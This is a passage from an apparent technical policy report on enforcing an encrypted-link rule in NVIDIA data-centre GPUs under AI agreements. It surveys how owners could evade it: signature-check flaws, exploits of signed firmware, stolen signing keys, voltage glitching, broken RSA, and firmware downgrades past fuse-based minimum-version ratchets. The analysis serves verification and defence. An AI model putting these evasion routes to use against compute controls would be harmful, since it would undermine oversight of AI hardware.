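Ampere, the generation before Hopper, needed more stages. SEC2 ran a separate program to load the GSP's firmware, and the driver had to extract and coordinate several pieces of code. One of these was FWSEC, which verified other firmware after each reset, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. Hopper and Blackwell replaced this sequence with the single exchange above, so a patch by the NVIDIA engineer Hubbard (2026) lets the Linux driver skip an older waiting step on both.

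A shorter chain leaves fewer places for a mistake, but NVIDIA is still changing the design. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that SEC2 can also start the GSP from Blackwell onwards. *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, a user's report about a broken desktop computer with a related chip, weakly supports this because the error message refers to a timeout in SEC2's secure boot. An auditor who had approved one generation's boot chain would therefore have to examine the next generation's too.

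### Which processor could hold the rule

Each of the four processors could do part of the work.

| Processor | What it verifies | What it could do for the encrypted-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| CEC1736 | The FSP's firmware | Reject FSP firmware that lacks the rule |
| FSP | The GSP's loader | Refuse to start the GSP until a guard has proved its identity |
| GSP | Its main control firmware, through the loader | Carry out the handshake and derive the session keys |
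| SEC2 | Signed commands and incoming data | Reject commands that do not come from the guard |

The GSP is the obvious place for the handshake because it already handles the driver's request for an encrypted session before its main control firmware starts. However, NVIDIA distributes the GSP's firmware with the driver, and the host supplies a copy each time the GPU starts. An owner who found a flaw in the signature check could substitute another file without modifying the board.

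The FSP is a safer place for the refusal because it runs before anything the host supplies, and the GSP cannot start by the normal route without it. A designer could leave the handshake in the GSP but have the FSP start only loaders that include the handshake. The FSP would then enforce only a simple condition, and the more complicated code for keys and certificates would stay in the GSP.

The CEC1736 is less suitable because it is a separate chip that an owner could try to replace or rewire, and some boards may not have one. Even if an owner defeated it, the GPU's own ROM would still verify the FSP's firmware.

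NVIDIA could not add the rule to the ROM on existing chips, because the ROM cannot be rewritten after manufacture. It would have to put the rule in replaceable firmware and rely on the ROM to stop altered versions from running.

### The management controllers

A server with NVIDIA GPUs may also have two management controllers. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an operator monitor, restart and update the server remotely. The HGX management controller (HMC) manages the board that carries the GPUs.

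NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for its GB200 rack list separate firmware packages for the two controllers. The HMC's package also contains firmware for the GPUs and external root-of-trust chips, so the HMC appears to be one route for new GPU firmware.

An owner who controls that route still needs firmware that passes the checks. According to the release notes, even NVIDIA's own recovery package for GPU firmware could fail an integrity check in version 1.3.2. When that happened, the update service rejected the package before installing anything, and the GPU stayed on its previous version.

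NVIDIA has twice had to fix a flaw that let an administrator of the BMC gain administrator access to the HMC. One flaw affected Hopper boards with eight GPUs. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed its severity as 8.1 out of 10 and said firmware version 1.6.0 fixed it. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes the other, which affected the GB200, GB300 and B300 and had a severity of 6.7. NVIDIA released an update for it in September 2025, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2025).

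The published descriptions do not suggest that either flaw made a GPU accept unsigned firmware. But someone who controls a management controller may not need altered firmware, because the FSP also provides a way to change the GPU's settings. The Linux documentation calls these settings "knobs", and its examples include the confidential-computing mode and the NVLink configuration. Each knob has an active value for the current session and a stored value for later starts, and can be changed without a firmware update.

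The documentation does not specify who may write to each knob, but an administrator can change the confidential-computing mode through the BMC. A compromised BMC could therefore probably turn off link encryption without invalidating any signature on the GPU's firmware.

The owner is normally the BMC's administrator, so they do not need to compromise anything. The flaws in the HMC would matter more if an agreement gave the owner the BMC but reserved the HMC for a Verifier, because such a flaw would then give the owner the Verifier's controls.

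The encrypted-only rule cannot be an ordinary setting, and even a lock on the setting could be faulty. Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) reports that an administrator could change unsupported registers in a microcontroller associated with the B300. The reported effects were data tampering and loss of service. NVIDIA has issued a patch.

### Flaws in the code that checks signatures

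If the owner cannot change the rule through the settings, they have to defeat secure boot. Secure boot can fail through a mistake in the checking code, a flaw in the signed firmware, a stolen key, physical interference or a mathematical weakness in the signature scheme.

A bug in the code that checks signatures can make a chip accept firmware the manufacturer has not signed. The owner could then remove the rule requiring encrypted links and install the altered firmware like any other update. If the bug affected every chip of a generation, one altered file would work on thousands of them.

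Whether a mistake can be repaired depends mainly on where it is. In 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the chip in Nintendo's Switch console, that let owners run unsigned code. Because the flaw was in ROM, NVIDIA and Nintendo could remove it only from newly made chips. A similar mistake in the FSP's ROM would leave existing GPUs permanently unable to guarantee the rule, although a CEC1736 might still block some altered firmware.

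In February 2025, AMD disclosed a repairable flaw in several generations of its Zen processors. They used an unsuitable hash function to check microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Google researchers had shown that this let an administrator load microcode that AMD had not signed. AMD replaced the faulty check through microcode and firmware updates, but these had to reach each server through its manufacturer and operator.

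Under an AI agreement, the owner might prefer the faulty version, so a Verifier would need to know which GPUs had the repair and be able to penalise the owner for any that did not.

Management controllers (BMCs) also check firmware signatures, but the first fix for a flawed check does not always work. Supermicro, a server manufacturer, fixed a flaw in its BMC firmware check in early 2025. In September, the security company Binarly reported a way around the fix, along with another flaw that let attackers install altered BMC firmware. Supermicro then issued further updates. An attacker who controlled a BMC would have lasting access to the settings and update routes described above, but would not get past a GPU's own signature checks that way.

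Attestation might reveal altered GPU firmware even after the signature check has failed, unless the attacker also controls the code that takes the measurements.

### Flaws in firmware that passes the check

A valid signature shows that the manufacturer approved the firmware, but the firmware may still contain bugs. An attacker can let the signed firmware start and then exploit a bug to take control.

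The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes such a case in servers. UEFI is the firmware that starts an ordinary computer, and most hardware makers build theirs from an open-source project called EDK II. The flaw dated from April 2008 and was in the code for starting a machine over a network. Google's researchers showed that an attacker on the network could run code before the operating system loaded. Their test machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was on.

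The attacker used a mistake outside the signature check to gain control of firmware that had already started, and could then disable the checks that followed. This attack would not directly bypass a GPU's secure boot, because the FSP runs independently of the host. But a similar flaw in the GSP's firmware could let an owner remove the encrypted-only rule from a running GPU.

NVIDIA has found flaws in its own low-level firmware as well:

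- On Hopper boards, a customer with access to a GPU could write to an unsupported register through a flaw in its VBIOS start-up firmware. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes the likely effect as a loss of service.
- On the DGX Spark, a critical flaw let privileged users reach protected areas of the chip. It could have allowed them to run their own code, according to a separate notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council.
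- Another DGX Spark flaw, in the system firmware, could also let a privileged attacker run code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.2.

These notices show that even with secure boot, there remains a substantial amount of code that can contain flaws, some of it in the most protected parts of NVIDIA's products. None of them shows that anyone removed a restriction from a data-centre GPU.

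Attestation may not detect this kind of failure. The GPU did start the approved firmware, so its measurements can match NVIDIA's reference values even after the attacker has taken over. A new report would help only if the GPU measured the running code again and the attacker could not interfere with that measurement. Restarting the GPU would probably clear changes that existed only in working memory, but the owner could repeat the attack after each restart.

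An exploit that runs as software can spread as easily as an altered firmware file. If 10,000 GPUs use the same vulnerable version, the owner can run the same program on all of them. The manufacturer can normally repair the firmware with an update, but the owner can undo the repair by reinstalling the vulnerable version unless the GPU blocks it. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists a return from Hopper board firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported, but that alone does not establish that the hardware would block it.

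Even a good repair can be slow to reach servers. The maintainers of EDK II published their advisory in October 2026, rating the vulnerability's severity 9.5 out of 10. In early December, server manufacturers were still distributing the repaired firmware one model at a time. The affected package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

AI could shorten the search for such mistakes. Google found the EDK II flaw in May with a system built on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September. Anthropic's model worked from the source code alone and also wrote a fix. For closed GPU firmware, the manufacturer should have an advantage because it can give its models the source code, while the owner may have only the compiled firmware. That advantage helps only if the manufacturer searches first and owners have to install its fixes.

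### The mining limiter

NVIDIA's restriction on cryptocurrency mining shows how a rule can fail even when secure boot works. In February 2021, the company launched the RTX 3060, a gaming card designed to limit Ethereum mining to about half its normal speed. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

The next month, NVIDIA released a test driver that accidentally included code for removing the limit in some configurations. Miners did not have to forge a signature, because NVIDIA had supplied the software. Independent developers also found ways to mine faster on the restricted cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on most of them.

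The encrypted-only rule would avoid part of this problem, because a GPU that requires a guard's signature does not have to identify the job it is running. With the limiter, developers could look for versions of the mining calculation that it handled differently.

But an accidental release would be just as damaging, because one properly signed test version that worked on every GPU could be used to bypass the rule on any of them. NVIDIA could reduce the risk by signing test firmware with a separate key that ordinary GPUs reject, or by tying each test version to the serial numbers of a few development chips.

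### A stolen signing key

A thief with the manufacturer's private key could sign a version of the firmware without the encrypted-link rule, and secure boot would accept it on every GPU that trusts the key. Copies could spread by email, including to owners who had no part in the theft.

NVIDIA has already lost signing keys of another kind. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ stole company data and demanded, among other things, that NVIDIA remove the mining limiter. The group's leak included two certificates for signing Windows software, with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software.

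There is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the keys for GPU firmware. Microsoft could distribute a list of files and certificates for Windows to block, but a GPU may lack a similar remedy. A GPU checks its firmware before it has a network connection, and its owner can keep it offline. To reject firmware signed with a stolen key, it needs a stored instruction that the owner cannot bypass or erase.

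Spare keys in the chip would let a manufacturer retire a stolen one. But someone has to send the chip the command that disables the stolen key, and an owner who wants to use that key will not send it. Without a spare, retiring the stolen key would make every later update impossible. Neither the Linux documentation nor Gu and colleagues describe how Hopper or Blackwell would replace a stolen root key.

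A Verifier who demanded attestation reports could still detect altered firmware signed with a stolen key, because its hash would differ from the approved version's. This check could fail if the thief had also stolen the key for NVIDIA's list of approved hashes or replaced the code that takes the measurements.

Requiring several parties to approve each signature would make a theft harder, although that choice also affects who can change the rule legitimately.

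### Physical interference with the check

An owner can also try to make a correct check give the wrong result. For example, briefly disturbing a chip's power can cause an error as it checks whether to run a piece of firmware. Petrie's offline-licensing proposal treats this as one of the main physical threats.

In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin used voltage disturbances to run their own code on the secure processors in three generations of AMD server chips. The attack did not rely on a bug, so AMD could not remove its cause by fixing one. The researchers also extracted keys that let them forge attestation reports. A physical attack on one chip can therefore help an attacker imitate an approved machine elsewhere, but it does not make other chips run altered firmware.

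According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. They consider such attacks difficult on a modern GPU and likely to destroy it. Disturbing the chip from outside might be less destructive, but no one appears to have publicly demonstrated such an attack on the FSP of an H100 or a Blackwell GPU.

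A low success rate would not necessarily protect the GPU. If each attempt took five seconds and one in a thousand worked, the owner would succeed after about 83 minutes on average, and a machine could make the attempts automatically. The chip could slow this down by waiting longer after each failure. Shutting down permanently after several failures might also disable the GPUs of honest owners with faulty power supplies.

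The labour is a bigger obstacle. If a technician needed one working day to fit and adjust the equipment for each GPU, ten technicians would take 100 working days to prepare 1,000 GPUs. They might also have to leave the equipment in place and repeat the attack after every restart. That would be a serious burden for a company trying to hide the work, but less of one for a government.

Engineers can make a chip check a signature twice, add random delays so that an attacker cannot easily time the disturbance, and include sensors for abnormal voltage. An update could add some of these protections to replaceable firmware. Changes to the ROM or the sensors would require a new chip.

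### Which signature algorithms the GPUs use

According to the Linux documentation, the Hopper and Blackwell loader has an RSA signature that uses a 3,072-bit key and a SHA-384 hash. The RSA signatures for FWSEC on Ampere are the same length, 384 bytes.

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number. The public key includes an exponent *e* and a number *n*, which is the product of two secret primes. To check a signature *s*, the chip computes *s*ᵉ mod *n*, the remainder when *s*ᵉ is divided by *n*. The result must match a value that the chip computes from the firmware's hash. With a 3,072-bit key, *n* has about 925 decimal digits. Anyone who found its prime factors could work out the private key and sign any firmware.

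No publicly known method can factor a number of that kind with existing computers. A sufficiently large quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994. Post-quantum schemes rest on other mathematical problems, which such a computer should not be able to solve efficiently.

An attacker who broke the firmware's signature algorithm could do anything a thief with the private key could. This would affect every GPU that relied on the algorithm, possibly across several generations and manufacturers. Replacing the key with another of the same kind would not help, because the attacker could forge signatures for the new key too.

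The rule would have a second weakness if the guard's signature used a broken algorithm. The owner could then forge the guard's part of the handshake and connect an ordinary computer, while the GPU ran genuine firmware. The manufacturer could probably replace the handshake's algorithm with an update, but the guard would need a matching update, and both sides would have to stop accepting the old algorithm.

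### The December 2026 announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the joint statement from Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

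The statement specifies no algorithms or methods, so it is unclear whether it applies to GPU firmware. It could refer to RSA, which protects parts of the internet and is not one of the post-quantum standards, but it could also refer to other widely used schemes. Even if RSA has a weakness, exploiting it might not be practical against a 3,072-bit key.

The assurance that there is no immediate threat is less comforting for a boot ROM than for a website, because a website's operator can change algorithms with a software update, while a GPU made in 2026 may still be checking its first firmware with the same algorithm several years later. An AI agreement might also outlast the present margin of safety.

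The NSA, which protects the most sensitive US government networks, advised the owners, operators and vendors of those networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (NSA, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also called for "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another. A deadline under the agency's CNSA 2.0 rules falls on 1 January, but the rules cover national security systems and do not oblige every owner of an AI cluster to change.

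### Moving the root key to a new scheme

NVIDIA could probably add a post-quantum check to part of the boot chain on existing GPUs. For example, new FSP firmware might require both the current RSA signature and a post-quantum signature before starting the GSP's loader. An attacker would then have to forge both signatures to get an altered loader to run.

The remaining problem is the FSP's own firmware. The first check on it is in ROM, and the public documentation does not name the algorithm that check uses. If it is RSA or another scheme that is later broken, an attacker could forge older-style FSP firmware that omits the new check. The GPU would accept the forged firmware before the post-quantum protection could run.

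A CEC1736 might help if NVIDIA could add a stronger check to it, because that chip also verifies the FSP's firmware. The protection would then depend on the owner being unable to replace or bypass that chip on the board. This could be adequate inside a secure enclosure, but it would not give the GPU its own post-quantum root of trust.

NVIDIA does not appear to have published a way to move the root keys of Hopper or Blackwell to a post-quantum scheme. Unless the chips have an undocumented option in ROM, a complete change will require new silicon. Its designer would have to provide more space for signatures. At the highest security level of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, a signature is 4,627 bytes long, about twelve times the length of the current RSA signature.

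Choosing the replacement is also harder when nobody can correct the choice later. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was affected, but a chip with HAWK in its ROM would have kept the weakness permanently. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack is far from practical, and ML-DSA remains secure against it.

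Hash-based signatures are a more conservative choice for a root key. Their security depends on hash functions, which secure boot needs anyway. The NSA already recommends two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware. Their main drawback is that the signer must never use the same one-time key twice. A manufacturer that signs a modest number of firmware releases can keep track of used keys more easily than a busy web server could.

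A new ROM could also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that the owner would have to break both to run altered firmware. The manufacturer would then have to protect two private keys and find room for a longer check. If the ROM included a switch for retiring one algorithm, that switch would need the same protection as the encrypted-only rule, because an owner who could operate it might retire the unbroken algorithm and leave only the broken one.

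## Whether older firmware can be brought back

An owner may be able to remove the encrypted-only rule from a GPU by reinstalling firmware that NVIDIA signed before the rule existed. This downgrade, or rollback, would not require forging a signature or stealing a key.

Secure boot alone does not prevent a downgrade, because the old signatures are still valid. An expiry date would help only if the GPU had a clock that its owner could not set. The manufacturer also cannot recall the old files. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for its DGX H100 and H200 servers, customers download firmware by hand from a support portal, so many of them probably have copies.

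### The minimum version

With rollback protection, a device runs firmware only if the release's version number *v* is at least *R*, a minimum stored in the device. The version number has to be in the signed part of the file, or the owner could edit it. The device must also store *R* where it can rise but never fall, which is why engineers call it a ratchet.

Suppose a manufacturer issues three releases. Release 1 predates the encrypted-only rule. Release 2 contains the rule, but a flaw lets an owner open a plaintext link. Release 3 fixes the flaw.

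| Stored minimum | Release 1 (no rule) | Release 2 (flawed rule) | Release 3 (repaired rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 1 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| *R* = 2 | Blocked | Runs | Runs |
| *R* = 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |

Installing release 3 may not raise *R*, and unless *R* is raised to 3, the owner can go back to an older release. If *R* is still 1, the owner can install release 3, show it to an inspector and return to release 1 the same day, removing the rule. If *R* is 2, the owner can no longer remove the rule, but can reinstall release 2 and exploit its flaw.

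Petrie warns that an owner could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips whose minimum firmware version is low enough to allow it. Those chips need not have run the flawed release. A GPU that went straight from release 1 to release 3 would still accept release 2 if nobody had raised its minimum.

Also, the check blocks only firmware that is too old. If release 4 introduced a new flaw, a GPU with *R* = 3 would still accept that release. The manufacturer would have to issue release 5 and raise the minimum again.

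A manufacturer may hesitate to raise the minimum firmware version as soon as a release comes out, because honest owners sometimes need to return to an older one. NVIDIA warns that version 1.6.0 of its firmware for Hopper boards might make a GPU disconnect from the server during start-up in Protected PCIe mode. If a new release had a fault like that and the minimum had already risen, the owner would have no working version until the manufacturer issued another. Waiting a month would give time to find such faults, but would also give every owner another month to downgrade.

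### Counting with fuses

Chips often store the minimum firmware version they will accept in one-time fuses. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* explains that on Jetson Orin computers, software can change each fuse bit from 0 to 1 but cannot change it back.

A burned fuse cannot be restored, which limits how a chip can count. The simplest method, called thermometer coding, burns one more fuse at each step, so the row of burned fuses grows like the liquid in a thermometer. Ordinary binary numbers use fewer bits, but counting up one step at a time would require resetting some burned fuses.

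| Minimum | One fuse per step | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1 | 0001 | 0001 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 3 | 0111 | 0011 |
| 4 | 1111 | 0100 |

The chip cannot count in ordinary binary, because going from 1 to 2 would require changing the last bit from 1 back to 0, and a burned fuse cannot be reset. With any encoding, each increase has to burn at least one fuse, so a field of *N* fuses allows at most *N* increases.

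A factory that writes the minimum only once does not have this problem. With N fuses, it can burn the pattern for any number from 0 to 2ᴺ − 1. Seven fuses can therefore record any minimum up to 127, but they allow only seven increases if the chip burns one fuse per increase.

The number of fuses therefore limits how many flawed releases a manufacturer can block after sale. Raising the minimum once a month would use up 32 fuses in two years and eight months, and raising it once a quarter would use them up in eight years. The index of NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists ten releases up to July 2026, so raising the minimum with every release would already have used ten fuses. A manufacturer can save fuses by giving several releases the same security number and raising it only after a serious flaw. But if a release without the rule had the same number as one with it, no minimum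 could block the first and allow the second.

Once all the fuses have burned, the minimum version cannot rise again, and the chip will accept every later release, including flawed ones. Petrie guesses that an AI chip may have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. That could be enough to keep raising the minimum, but licensing and replacement keys might need the same bits.

### The DRIVE example

NVIDIA has published a detailed account of a ratchet for DRIVE, its computing platform for cars. Data-centre GPUs may work differently, but the account shows which choices a designer has to make and where an owner might interfere.

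NVIDIA's *Ratcheting* describes two sets of fuses that determine the minimum version of NVIDIA's own firmware a chip will accept. NVIDIA burns the first set on the production line, as a binary number that software cannot change later. The second set can be burned after sale, one fuse per step. The chip adds the two values to get the minimum.

MB1, the first piece of replaceable start-up code, has seven factory fuses and 32 field fuses. The minimum is the sum of the factory value, which can be up to 127, and the field value, which can be up to 32, so it can reach 159. If all 39 fuses used thermometer coding, they would give only 39 steps. If a chip leaves the factory with a value of 5 and later burns two field fuses, its minimum becomes 7. A chip made after those updates can start at 7 with all 32 field fuses unused.

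An increase after sale works roughly like this for the main start-up firmware:

1. The firmware passes its version number to the bootloader, the program that prepares the operating system.
2. The bootloader compares that number with the minimum in the fuses.
3. It checks a separate opt-in fuse, which shows whether the device's manufacturer wants field updates to the ratchet. If not, it skips the update.
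4. DRIVE keeps two copies of its start-up software, A and B. If the minimum needs to rise, the bootloader chooses the lower of their two version numbers as the new value.
5. It checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature. If any of them is unsuitable, it continues starting the computer and tries again next time.
6. If the conditions are suitable, it burns the fuses and reports the result to the operating system.
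7. On devices in security mode, it then blocks further fuse burning before the operating system takes over.

The last step protects against malicious software raising the minimum above every available release, which would leave the device with nothing to run. A data-centre ratchet would need the same protection. It would have to withstand a saboteur who might try to disable thousands of GPUs by raising the minimum, as well as an owner who might try to keep it low.

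Several of the other steps suit a carmaker better than a Verifier. The opt-in fuse makes raising the minimum optional, and NVIDIA notes that only software enforces the check on it. An owner trying to evade the encrypted-only rule would not opt in. That owner could also leave an old release in copy B, which would keep the minimum low even if they kept updating copy A.

Postponing the fuse burn creates another way to bring back older firmware. The delay makes sense in a car, which should still start on a cold morning even if the chip is too cold to burn a fuse safely. But a data-centre owner controls the cooling and the power supply, and could perhaps keep one of the conditions out of range at every start so that the fuse never burns. To protect the encrypted-only rule, the accelerator could refuse to send or receive work over its links until the fuse had burned. It would then stay idle during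 a cooling fault, which is more acceptable in a server than in a car.

Protection against older firmware also depends on which code compares the versions. On DRIVE, the code that loads a piece of firmware often checks its version before running it, and the firmware then checks itself. The firmware of NVIDIA's small Falcon processors has only the self-check, and the documentation lists the loader's check as still "to be determined". A self-check is weaker because the old firmware has to start before it can reject itself. If that firmware predates the check, or has a flaw that an attacker can exploit before the check runs, the minimum version requirement may not stop it.

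The number of fuses also varies between components. Three Falcon units each have 16 field fuses and only two or three factory fuses. For the device manufacturer's software, 128 fuses protect a single configuration file that lists the minimum versions of the other components. The manufacturer can therefore raise several minimums at once by issuing a new file and burning one fuse.

### What is public about the H100

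There is much less public evidence about data-centre GPUs. Petrie's inference that the H100 can block old firmware is based on NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100. According to the brief, the card has "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation".

The brief attributes these functions to the CEC, a separate controller, so the card may store the minimum version outside the GPU. The GPU's own FSP checks the same firmware again, but the public descriptions do not show whether it also compares versions. If it checks only signatures, an owner who replaced or bypassed the CEC could install an older release, which the GPU would accept because NVIDIA had signed it. The CEC would then matter much more for preventing downgrades than for blocking altered firmware.

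If the CEC keeps the minimum in rewritable memory, that memory also needs protection against copying. Otherwise, an owner could save its contents before an update and restore them later, lowering the minimum again. Storing the minimum in fuses prevents this.

The CEC protects the firmware stored on the card, but the GSP's main control firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver, so an owner might get older GSP firmware by installing an older driver. If the encrypted-only rule were in the GSP firmware, the FSP would have to check the version of the firmware the host supplied to prevent this. The public documents don't make clear whether it does.

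### What "not supported" means

According to a note on NVIDIA's Secure AI page, downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is not supported. This note is the closest thing to a public statement about downgrades on data-centre boards. The restriction begins with a release that matters for link encryption, since NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* list 1.8.0 as the minimum for Protected PCIe.

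The note could mean that NVIDIA will not help a customer who downgrades, that the update software will not install the older file, or that the hardware will not run it. It does not mention fuses or a stored minimum version. It applies to customers "using Secure AI", whereas a burned fuse would block old firmware for every use of the GPU. This wording is only weak evidence of a support policy, because the whole page is for Secure AI customers.

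NVIDIA also explains how to downgrade firmware in a 2024 guide for the DGX H100. Administrators set a "ForceUpdate" flag on the server's management controller, install the older package and then clear the flag. Those instructions predate firmware 1.8.0, but the July 2026 index still lists a chapter called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade". The GPU board packages had already reached 1.9.0 by an earlier release that year, according to NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*. The flag may work for only some components.

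For the retimers, small chips that restore weakened signals, "not supported" does mean that a downgrade fails. NVIDIA uses the phrase in its list of known issues, where it reports that from bundle 26.07.2 onwards, returning to an earlier bundle fails for the retimer firmware, even though its version number is the same in both bundles. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation. So something other than a comparison of version numbers blocks the retimer downgrade, and this failure is not evidence of what would happen to the GPU.

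A laboratory could settle this with one spare server. It would install 1.8.0, set the flag and try to install 1.7.1. If the update software blocked the installation, the laboratory could write the old image directly to the board's memory chip and switch the server on. Only if the board rejected the image at that stage would the test show that the hardware blocks the old release. No such test appears to have been published, so a Verifier should not yet rely on the note as evidence of a ratchet.

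### Minimum versions in newer systems

NVIDIA's documentation for its NVLink switches is clearer. The manual for the switches' management controller describes a setting called "MinimumSecurityVersion", the lowest security version that an operator can install. The setting applies separately to the management controller, the processor, a reconfigurable chip and the switch chips themselves. An external root-of-trust chip stores the minimum version for each.

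In one of the manual's examples, the management controller's minimum security version is 1, while in another its firmware version is 88.0002.1132. The security version is evidently a separate number that rises much less often. An inspector who checked only the firmware version could not tell which older releases the controller would accept.

The example also lists one action for updating the minimum and another for revoking keys. This suggests that an operator or a management program has to request a higher minimum after installing new firmware. A cooperative operator could do that across a whole data centre with a short program, but an operator who didn't want to cooperate could leave the minimum at 1.

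Revoking a key is a cruder way to block old firmware. In the example, 57 of the 64 numbered keys are revoked and seven are still allowed. If a manufacturer used one key to sign every release that lacks the rule, revoking that key would block them all. But it would also block any good release signed with the same key, and few keys remain.

These controls cover the switches in an NVLink network. NVIDIA's update guide for the GB200 rack (2025) explains how to install firmware, restart the equipment and confirm the new versions, but has no step for raising the minimum firmware version. Its example of a compute tray lists external root-of-trust chips for the management controller, the CPUs and the reconfigurable chips, but none for the GPUs. A minimum for the GPU's firmware would therefore probably have to be inside the GPU, and NVIDIA has not published how many steps it has or who can raise it.

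Caliptra could make it easier to check whether future chips accept older firmware. It is an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began developing for data-centre chips. Its published design gives firmware a security version number and reserves fuses to record the minimum version allowed, which can be raised in up to 128 steps for the main firmware. Another fuse can disable the check against this minimum, so an auditor would have to confirm that the manufacturer had not burned it. There is no public confirmation that Hopper or Blackwell GPUs use Caliptra.

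### Recovery images

A failed update can leave a device unable to start, so manufacturers supply recovery images, which are spare copies of firmware that can get it running again. A good recovery image is simple, well tested and rarely changed, so it may be old.

If the ratchet applies to recovery images, each time it increases it may make the existing recovery image unusable when the owner needs it. If the ratchet exempts them, the owner can deliberately break the normal firmware and start the GPU from a recovery image without the encrypted-only rule.

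NVIDIA's guide for the GB200 includes an example of a recovery package whose firmware for the external root-of-trust chips, version 01.03.0196, was older than the installed version, 01.04.0008. The update tool marked the installed version as up to date, and the example does not show whether the chips would have accepted the older one. For the GPUs, the package contained version 1.0.61.0 and the installed version was 97.00.82.00.13. These numbers follow different schemes, so they do not show which firmware is newer.

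A second copy of the firmware on the device can create the same problem. If DRIVE finds its start-up code is too old, it enters a recovery mode or, at a later stage, may try the other copy. The CPU side of a GB200 tray also tries a second copy when the first will not start, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for that system. An owner could deliberately damage the first copy so that the device starts from the second, so both copies have to meet the minimum version.

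The safest recovery image would only receive and check a new update. It would block workload traffic on every link and would not start the processors that run AI jobs. An old version would pose less risk because it would have no plaintext mode to exploit, but a flaw in its update code could still let an attacker take control.

Recovery also has to work before anyone raises the minimum firmware version across a large fleet. Besides the GB200's faulty GPU recovery package, NVIDIA has reported that a recovery function for the switches' root-of-trust chips did not work. In both cases, operators could use ordinary update packages instead. But if an ordinary package caused the fault and the minimum blocked the previous version, they would have to wait for NVIDIA to send a new one.

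A factory reset must also leave the minimum firmware version unchanged. NVIDIA requires GB200 operators to reset the storage of both management controllers and the CPUs after using debug tokens, which unlock functions for finding faults. A minimum recorded in burned fuses would survive such a reset, but one kept in ordinary storage might not.

### Components with separate versions

An owner needs to downgrade only the weakest component that can open a link or move data across it. According to NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2*, the GPU board of a DGX H100 has at least seven kinds of component with their own firmware versions, including the GPUs, NVLink switches, management controller and retimers.

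NVIDIA's examples list 33 entries for firmware and configuration data in one compute tray and 16 in one switch tray. At those counts, a full GB200 rack, with 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, would have 738 entries. Many of these, such as the firmware of a solid-state drive, probably have no effect on the encrypted-only rule, but someone would still have to establish which ones do and whether each has its own ratchet.

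Mixing firmware versions can also create weaknesses that no single release had. If seven components each accept two versions, the owner can choose from 128 combinations, and the manufacturer may have tested only two. For example, a new GPU release might rely on the switch to reject plaintext traffic, while an older switch release relies on the GPU to do so. Both would pass their version checks, but neither would reject plaintext traffic.

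NVIDIA reduces this problem on the DGX H100 by requiring customers to update the whole GPU board at once. But the retimer example shows that part of a bundle can fail to downgrade while NVIDIA's instructions still allow for other downgrades. The bundle number therefore does not reliably show which firmware each component is running.

A manufacturer could instead sign one list of approved versions for the whole board and protect that list with a ratchet, much as DRIVE does for the device manufacturer's software. The GPU would open its links to work only if every relevant component matched the list. Each new list would use one fuse, however many components had changed. But replacing a broken part with a spare that has older firmware could stop the whole board until a technician updated the spare.

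### Chips that were never ratcheted

A manufacturer can set the minimum firmware version on new chips before they leave the factory. Petrie proposes doing this for offline licensing and asking existing owners to raise the minimum when they install the new firmware. The approach is weaker for chips already sold, because their owners have to cooperate at least once.

Some chips miss updates for innocent reasons. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, two users reported that their H100s had start-up firmware too old for confidential computing. One of them eventually got the newer version from a supplier. Other GPUs may miss updates because they are spares in storage or are on networks with no internet connection. If a system postpones fuse burning, some GPUs may have the new firmware but not the new minimum version.

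Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and 2% of them were never ratcheted. Those 2,000 GPUs can still run a release without the encrypted-only rule, even though 98% of the fleet is protected. If they were as fast as the GPUs that trained DeepSeek's V3, and the owner could connect them equally well, they could do the same training in about 57 days.

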